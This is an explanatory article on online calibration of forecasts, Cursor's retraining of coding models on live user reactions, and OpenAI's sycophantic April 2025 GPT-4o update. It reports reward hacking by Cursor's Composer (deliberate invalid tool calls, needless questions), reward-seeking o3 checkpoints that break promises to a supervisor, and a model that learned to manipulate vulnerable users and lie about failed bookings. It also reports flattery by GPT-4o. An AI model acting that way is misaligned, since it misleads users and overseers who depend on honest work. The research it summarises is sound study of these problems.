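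Ramalingam and colleagues found a simpler method, which extends the rule of Gibbs and Candès. Each group has its own number, and the margin for a case is the sum of its groups' numbers. A miss raises those numbers and a hit lowers them. In their experiments, this reached the target coverage faster than Bastani and colleagues' method. The guarantee they proved is weaker than the one for the original rule. For a group with a constant share of cases, the guaranteed gap shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as much data. Ramalingam and colleagues suspect that the true rate is much better but could not prove it.

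All these guarantees cover only the groups that somebody thought to list.

### Adjusting faster, and what it costs

A larger step size follows drift faster but makes the setting less steady. In one simplified model of drift, Gibbs and Candès show that their error bound is tightest when the step size is proportional to the square root of the speed of drift. Drift that is four times as fast therefore calls for a step twice as large, but operators rarely know how fast the drift is.

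In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several copies of the rule side by side with different step sizes. Copies that have done well recently get more weight. After every time step, the program also divides a little weight equally among all the copies, so that one with a large step size, useless when conditions are stable, can take over soon after a sudden change. Gibbs and Candès also respond to an objection from Bastani and colleagues that the original rule may never find the right setting and may reach 90% coverage only because intervals that are too wide cancel out others that are too narrow. In tests on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts, the new version didn't show this pattern.

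Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this instability is unavoidable. If a perfect forecaster in a stable world gives intervals that each have exactly a 10% chance of missing, its count of misses over 10,000 forecasts will typically differ from 1,000 by about 30 through luck alone. The rule with a step of 0.005 never lets the count exceed 1,000 by more than 21. That limit is tighter than the perfect forecaster's typical variation, and the rule can meet it only by widening intervals after misses that were bad luck.

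Gui and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees that the gap between average and target coverage will shrink faster than 1/√T, as the original rule does, its intervals must keep departing from the ideal ones even when nothing is drifting. A looser guarantee requires almost no such departure. To show this, they run ordinary conformal prediction and override it only when the next result could violate the guarantee. In simulations of 250,000 steps with a loose guarantee, the overrides had little effect. But each override predicts either "anything" or "nothing", the uninformative answers that Bastani and colleagues warned about. How to keep intervals informative during drift while maintaining the guarantee remains an open question.

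Another approach leaves the intervals alone until there is evidence of drift. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) tests one such method, DriftOCP, which recalibrates when it detects a change. In simulations, it was steady during stable periods and adapted quickly after shifts. Gui and colleagues note that work combining drift detection with recalibration lacks a guarantee that holds for every possible data sequence.

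### Predictions that change what they predict

The original bound holds for any data, so it still holds when people react to the forecasts. Whether those forecasts are good is a separate question, which *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 2020, Perdomo and three colleagues gave the problem a mathematical framework, which they called performative prediction.

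A toy rule shows the main behaviour. Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road each morning by repeating the previous day's delay, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If x is today's prediction, today's delay, and so tomorrow's prediction, is

x(next) = c + e·x

where c is the delay if the app predicts none and e measures how strongly drivers react. With c = 30 minutes and e = −0.5, the predictions run 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and settle at 20. In general they settle at c/(1 − e), because each round multiplies the distance from that point by e, and this distance shrinks only if e lies between −1 and 1. With c = 44 and e = −1.2 the balancing point is also 20, but an app that starts at 21 goes to 18.8, then 21.4, then 18.3, and swings further every day. Retraining more often would only make it swing sooner.

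The framework calls a settled prediction performatively stable, meaning that no other prediction would better fit the data that the settled one produces. The operator sees a well-calibrated system and has no reason to change it. But stability does not account for the data that a different prediction would have produced. In the first example, the stable prediction of 20 minutes leads to a delay of 20 minutes, but if the app falsely announced 30 minutes, the delay would be 15.

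Under some conditions a stable point is nearly as accurate as possible, but Perdomo gives an example where it is the worst choice available. In the example, an event's probability is always 1 percentage point nearer to 50% than the forecast, so an event forecast at 30% happens 31% of the time. For a forecast of exactly 50%, the probability is 49% or 51%, depending on whether the rule treats 50% as above or below the midpoint. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it can be calibrated as closely as desired, but the average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest possible here. Always forecasting 0%, or always 100%, would reduce it to 0.01.

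Random switching between predictions is relevant when decisions depend on a cut-off. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students with poor predicted chances. Suppose that 30% of a group of 1,000 students drop out without help and 10% with it, and that counsellors help anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. No single prediction for the group can be right, because predicting 20% or less leads to a dropout rate of 30%, and predicting anything higher leads to 10%. If a system randomly gives half the students 20.0% and the other half 20.1%, 200 students drop out, and the predictions pass any check that groups similar scores together. A prediction of 30% for everyone would look three times too high, but only 100 students would drop out because all of them would get help.

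Perdomo proves that calibrated predictions of this sort always exist and that standard online methods can find them efficiently, even when people respond abruptly at a cut-off. He concludes that online calibration naturally leads to stability rather than optimality. In his forecasting example, a forecast of 0% nearly prevents the event and a forecast of 100% nearly guarantees it. Both are equally accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to issue.

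### The need for a right answer

All the interval methods above require the outcome of each forecast before the next one is made. Gibbs and Candès listed delayed outcomes as an open problem in 2021. Their argument still gives a bound when outcomes arrive late, but each outstanding outcome can add 0.9 to the surplus of misses. A service that makes 50 forecasts a day and waits eight weeks for each outcome, the longest wait for a diagnosis in Kopanitsa's systems, has 2,800 outcomes outstanding. Its worst-case surplus is about 2,540 misses instead of 21, and it would take almost seven years of forecasts to guarantee an error rate within 2 points of the target.

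Wrong feedback does more harm than late feedback, because waiting doesn't correct it. The proof covers only the recorded error rate, which the rule steers to 10% even if the record is wrong. If the people who check the results mark 8 failures as successes in every 100 cases, the true error rate will settle at 18%.

When correct answers don't become available on their own, an operator can sometimes pay people to provide them. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) applies the rule to labelling cells by type. It uses a separate setting for each type, and experts review randomly chosen cases. This works because an expert can usually tell what type a cell is. It is harder to record whether a chatbot gave a lonely user good advice or was fair to both sides of a dispute. No later event settles the question, competent reviewers disagree, and the signal that is available quickly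 and in large amounts is whether the user liked the answer.

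## Cursor's coding models: retraining on user behaviour every few hours

Programmers react quickly to code that an AI system writes for them. They keep it, delete it or complain, usually within an hour. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, collects these reactions and retrains its models on them several times a day. (Its owner renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported.)

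Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model's actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. Developers usually do this on simulated tasks before release, but Cursor also does it after release, on its customers' own work. The company serves a version of the model, records how users respond, turns the responses into rewards, changes the weights to raise the average reward, tests the result and releases it. It then repeats the process with users' responses to the new version.

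### Cursor Tab: when to suggest and when to stay silent

Cursor first used the loop on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and lets them accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The problem was that wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could know what a programmer will do next.

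One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had one in 2022 that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, with a reward that in simplified form looks like this:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
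- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing exactly when p is above 25%. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

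User data can teach the model how likely people are to accept a suggestion, but the threshold for showing one is a judgement about how many interruptions a useful suggestion is worth. A central update applies the same threshold to everyone, including programmers who find interruptions much more annoying than average.

The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and reject fewer. For example, if they had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790, accept 253 and reject 537 instead of 750, which is over a quarter fewer rejections. That is a benefit, though acceptance doesn't establish that the code was correct.

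### Why the data have to be fresh

For every suggestion in a batch, Cursor's training program works out which change to the weights would make that suggestion more likely. It multiplies each change by the suggestion's reward, then averages over the batch to get the update. This average points towards higher reward only if the suggestions came from the version being updated, so Cursor needs data from that version, known as on-policy data.

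Suppose the old version offered edit A 10% of the time in some situation and edit B 90% of the time, and the new version does the reverse. Out of 100 old examples, only 10 show how users react to A, which the new version offers 90% of the time. Cursor could correct for this by counting each of those 10 examples nine times, but then a few odd reactions would distort the result. Cursor avoids this problem by releasing the new version and collecting users' reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle for Tab.

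### Composer: rewards from a whole conversation

Composer does much more than Tab. It is an agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and answers questions at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop that takes about five hours. The post is undated, but AI Beat discussed it in March 2026 in *the agent learns to dodge*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from users' interactions with the current version. It turns these into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new version through its tests. If it finds no significant regressions, it releases the new version to users who let Cursor choose their model.

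Cursor trains on live use mainly because a simulation can copy a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. Models may also behave differently in simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes work out that an environment is fake and then try tricks to get a better reward there. This supports training on real use, but it also makes tests before release less reliable, since those use artificial tasks too.

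Frequent releases can also hide a slow decline from tests that compare each version only with the previous one. At five hours per cycle, Cursor could release about 34 versions a week. If each one made Composer edit files 1% less often than the last, any single comparison would probably miss the change, but the rate would fall by 29% over the week. Comparing every version with the same older version would reveal the decline. Regulators who approve each release separately would also struggle to keep up.

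Cursor compared Composer 1.5 with and without live retraining in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, and the measures come from real work. The first two changes are small. For example, if 80 in 100 edits had persisted before and the change is relative, about 82 would persist now. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures.

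The first two measures also closely resemble the reward, which Cursor builds from users' responses and the model's edits, so an improvement in them is mainly evidence that training raised what it was meant to raise. An edit can persist because it is good or because nobody has noticed a bug in it. A shorter wait is welcome unless the model saves the time by checking less. The measures also leave out how many requests ended without an edit, which turned out to matter, and whether the code is secure and colleagues can maintain it.

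### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer acts on a programmer's computer through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, such as to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it.

Training can make broken calls more common without anything like a plan, although Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. For example, Composer might make a valid call on 980 of 1,000 hard tasks and a broken call on the other 20. Most of the valid attempts fail and earn a negative reward, so the update makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely. Cursor has discarded the broken calls, so they don't affect the update. But the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 100%, so when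 valid calls become less likely, other actions become more likely, and these can include broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. In a simple example with made-up numbers (not Cursor's), an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, and a question earns 0. If the edit has a 40% chance of being kept, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking earns more on average. With an 80% chance, the expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so editing earns more.

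This logic made Tab more pleasant, but it suits Composer less well because Composer's users have asked for work to be done, while Tab's suggestions appear unrequested. Many Composer users would rather it attempt an edit with a 40% chance of success than ask them a question, because they can quickly undo a bad edit.

With the numbers above, the retreat from editing would stop once Composer edited only when its chance of success was over 50%. In reality, a quirk in Cursor's reward meant that the incentive never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor hasn't described the quirk. One that would have a similar effect is to score each edit against the current average for edits while leaving questions at 0. Suppose four kinds of task are equally common, and users keep 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the edits on them:

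| Stage | Requests that get an edit | Edits that users keep | Tasks where asking now scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | the 50% and 30% tasks |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | the 70% tasks |
| 3 | 25% | 90% | none |

Whenever Composer stops attempting the riskiest edits, the average rises and the next riskiest edits fall below the new average. The share of edits that users keep, a measure like the one at the top of Cursor's A/B results, rises from 60% to 90% while the model becomes much less useful.

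Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour, but it gives no details of the change. In the +1/−1 example, one fix would be to subtract 0.3 for each question, which would make editing worthwhile above a 35% chance of success. A larger penalty would make Composer guess again on ambiguous requests, where Cursor wants it to ask. Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, as with Tab's threshold.

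### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage between the user's reaction and the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model, and each attempted hack becomes a "bug report" on the reward.

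Users can discourage some cheating, since a programmer left with code that doesn't run will probably complain, and the complaint lowers the reward. But a successful hack is evidence that the reward did not capture what users wanted. In both of Cursor's cases, the reward kept favouring the bad behaviour until staff changed the training. Cursor found the editing problem by tracking the editing rate, after the user reactions that fed the reward had failed to correct it. In the meantime, customers got needless questions. This case is therefore better evidence for monitoring statistics outside the reward than for relying on users to punish cheating.

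Users can only report what they notice. Suppose Composer suppresses an error message instead of fixing the error, or weakens a failing test so that it passes. The programmer may keep the edit, and training then reinforces the trick. A security hole may take months to surface, but feedback on Composer's edits typically arrives within an hour. The hacks that users report are therefore likely to be the less harmful ones.

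The claim about simulations is also too strong. According to the website Random Chaos, Cursor found new kinds of reward hacking while training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks. For some tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. The model recovered details of the missing code from leftover cache files and by decompiling Java programs. Developers caught this without involving customers, and in a simulation they can also plant traps for which they know the right answer.

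Cursor expects Composer to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. Such feedback would be less frequent but more informative, and it might expose some tricks that users miss in a quick look. It would also be harder to keep on-policy. If a task takes six hours and Cursor replaces the model every five, the user will be judging a version that has already been replaced.

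### When training strengthens the pursuit of reward

Cursor can fix each hack it finds, but a model that had learned to pursue reward in general would be harder to fix. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require this. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker may also behave well for as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

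Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards good service. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one harmless coding style and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style their grader supposedly preferred, the model was favouring the grader over its users.

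The documents had to contrast the two parties' tastes, because when documents in early trials described only one party's taste, models inferred that the others shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct party each time.

They then tested checkpoints (versions saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership more often on average, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

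Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading in documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at a rate close to 87%.

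Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5, the open model on which Cursor based Composer 2 and 2.5, changed far less.

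Longer reward training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why a trait can spread when nobody rewards it. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait becomes more common if it is correlated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The researchers trained a very small model in which a trait was correlated with good actions but had no influence on the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

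Frequent updates can compound such an effect. Suppose half of a coding model's answers end in a confident summary, and those answers happen to contain slightly better code, so users keep 60% of their edits and 50% of the others. If every update scaled each style's share of answers in proportion to how often users kept its edits, confident summaries would appear in 86% of answers after ten updates, which take about two days at Composer's pace. Real updates would probably cause a much smaller shift, but in the same direction.

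In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Habits that suit one kind of task earn little reward on the others, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them.

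### From the laboratory to live use

Composer's live training is varied in this sense, because it covers many customers' projects and scores them all by the same rules. Automated checks supplied the reward in the o3 run, whereas Composer's live reward comes largely from people. A model that optimizes for people's reactions is closer to serving them than one that optimizes for a hidden test. But the reward reflects only what Cursor's software records of those reactions, and both of Composer's hacks exploited the difference between the two. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a model normally gets before release, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

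An experiment at Anthropic suggests that cheating can stay confined to graded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. This is reassuring for a product whose training ends at release, but live retraining grades ordinary work too, so whether cheating stays out of that work depends on whether the model recognises that it is being graded.

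More reinforcement learning does not have to mean more cheating, either. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) describes a test by the security startup Gray Swan with 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while Grok 4.7's rate was in double figures. Low rates are encouraging, but a reward-seeker that recognised the test would also score well. Cursor could get more direct evidence by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to versions of Composer from before and after several months of live retraining, if it has kept those versions.

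Cursor still relies heavily on simulation. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated copy of its own software, with 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for Composer 2. When the model made mistakes, Cursor also gave it written hints, which are more specific feedback than a user's decision to keep or delete an edit.

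Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer trained on a particular organisation's own use. This would make updates local rather than central, but the reward is so noisy that training needs large batches of data. A small firm would struggle to supply enough, as would a small hospital trying to recalibrate a risk score on its own patients.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. By then they had released Grok 4.5, the first model they built together, and its successor, Grok 4.6. Few other firms have described retraining a deployed model within hours, though Lyft has for its system that matches drivers with riders. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up ratings, but for an occasional release rather than continuously.

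## The April 2025 update to GPT-4o: training on user approval

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and released a version that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when doing so is inaccurate or against the users' interests.

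### Release and rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April they had decided that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt to tone it down.
- On Monday 28 April, they began returning everyone to an earlier version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable.

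OpenAI said the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

That example comes from a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which also found a problem with the rollback. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. A rollback replaces all of a model's weights, so OpenAI could not use one to remove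 the flattery while keeping the improvement in coding.

### How approval outweighed the other signals

Like Cursor, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, but its reward is a weighted sum of several signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's specification, and whether users like it.

OpenAI believes the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval.

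| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The preferred answer flips at a weight of about 29%, although neither answer has changed.

The update also contained changes to memory and newer training data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Those separate tests offer weak reassurance about the combined update, as the same numbers illustrate. With a 20% weight on approval, the candid answer still wins. If another change lowers the candid answer's quality score from 0.8 to 0.7, that change alone also leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.70 to 0.60. With both changes in one model, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

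A small difference in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for the standard training objective, which raises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. If training reaches its optimum,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes. Suppose the model starts by flattering 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and β is 10. With no weight on approval, the flattering answer's reward is 0.2 lower, so its odds shrink by a factor of e^−2 and flattery falls to about 3%. With a 40% weight its reward is 0.08 higher, and flattery rises to 36%. If β is 30, it rises to 73%.

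Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on agreeing with a user's false belief. In the example, the penalty would be 0.08. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false. The penalty also only prevents an increase, so the original 20% remains.

### How much flattery comes from approval

A model's sycophancy before it is trained on user approval may matter more than the approval data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models, using three benchmarks. After learning from example conversations, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by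 4.2 percentage points on average.

These models learned from prepared sets of paired answers, whereas OpenAI used live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own customers. The results still fit the GPT-4o case fairly well. They suggest that much of the model's sycophancy was probably there before OpenAI trained on those ratings, which would explain why it remained after the company rolled back the update.

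People do not always prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, they preferred the more agreeable answer 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. The rest were ties. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap grew from about 9 points to 23. But in another collection, annotators from five countries, working under different instructions, chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often for such claims.

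A developer who looks at the average would therefore see a mild and mostly harmless preference for agreement, while some users' ratings favor agreement most strongly where a correction is most needed. Memory can also increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI said memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

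### Why the checks failed

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users rather than people seeking reassurance. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, although the company's specification discouraged it and OpenAI was already researching related problems. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

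OpenAI also gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily when they had it. As a check against bad updates, this staged rollout had the same weakness as Cursor's comparison of its coding models, because the trial and the new reward signal both measured whether users liked the answers.

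Only the tests in which people talked to the model picked up the problem. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few experts' impressions.

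Vocal users objected almost immediately after the full release, although trial users had liked the same model. OpenAI says it focused on short-term feedback and neglected how people's experience develops over time. For example, someone may enjoy one compliment but tire of repeated ones.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the user trials look good;
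- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- base its use of feedback more on long-term satisfaction;
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

The best evidence of improvement is in how the models respond to people in crisis. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also changed many other things between the two models, so the comparison can't show which of the promised reforms helped.

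The everyday tendency to agree with users shows less sign of improvement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On one benchmark, it sided with users' stated views 72% of the time by default and 55% of the time when given a paragraph of instructions to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, its accuracy was 60% without the instructions and 82% with them. ChatGPT adds its own system prompt, so its users may see different behaviour. Still, the large effect of one paragraph suggests that the default reflects a choice as much as a technical limit.

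Naveed and Fain also had about 400 people talk to different versions of the model. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. An operator that watches satisfaction therefore has a reason to undo a successful correction. OpenAI came under this kind of pressure in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

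### Learning whom to flatter

A sycophancy test can also miss the worst cases, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed five months before the GPT-4o update in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

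In one setting, the simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognise the 2% from cues in their background and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly. It scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training. A trial on real users would probably look good too, because the targeted users would give higher ratings and nobody else would notice a difference.

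The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harmful advice, though it could improve the model's test scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data. In a travel-booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

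Simulated users are easier to exploit than real ones, and the background texts contained hints about who was gullible, although the targeting also appeared without such hints. The experiment shows that an average over all users, in a test or a trial, can't rule out that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o did so.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

The largest set of experiments on personal conflicts is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The team first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The technology site The Decoder quotes an example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the most popular human reply was that visitors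 should take their rubbish home.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a 7-point scale, those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those who got a critical one, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

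The comparison may overstate the effect in ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that it compares one chatbot with another built to resist the user, and that nobody made a decision without AI. Their own experiment included a group without a chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, and recorded which way each person was leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic by their measure, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought opposing choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers to factual tasks slightly more accurate. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted it would push people further apart.

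A more sycophantic version lost most or all of this benefit, and choices made with it were no longer clearly different from those made without AI. Both studies give an operator choosing between two versions of a model reason to prefer the less sycophantic one, even though ordinary AI advice may still be better than none.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. People with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), but they spent no less time with others.

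These studies differ on which chatbots people prefer. In a separate test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 55% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to a neutral one and a challenging one, mostly because they felt understood. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer about as much agreement as current models give to either more or less, which would explain why users protested at the flattery in April 2025 and at its removal in August.

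### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests spread on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from that period. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, mainly for work. Many objected to losing the choice of which model to use. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are more useful for understanding why users protested than for estimating how many did.

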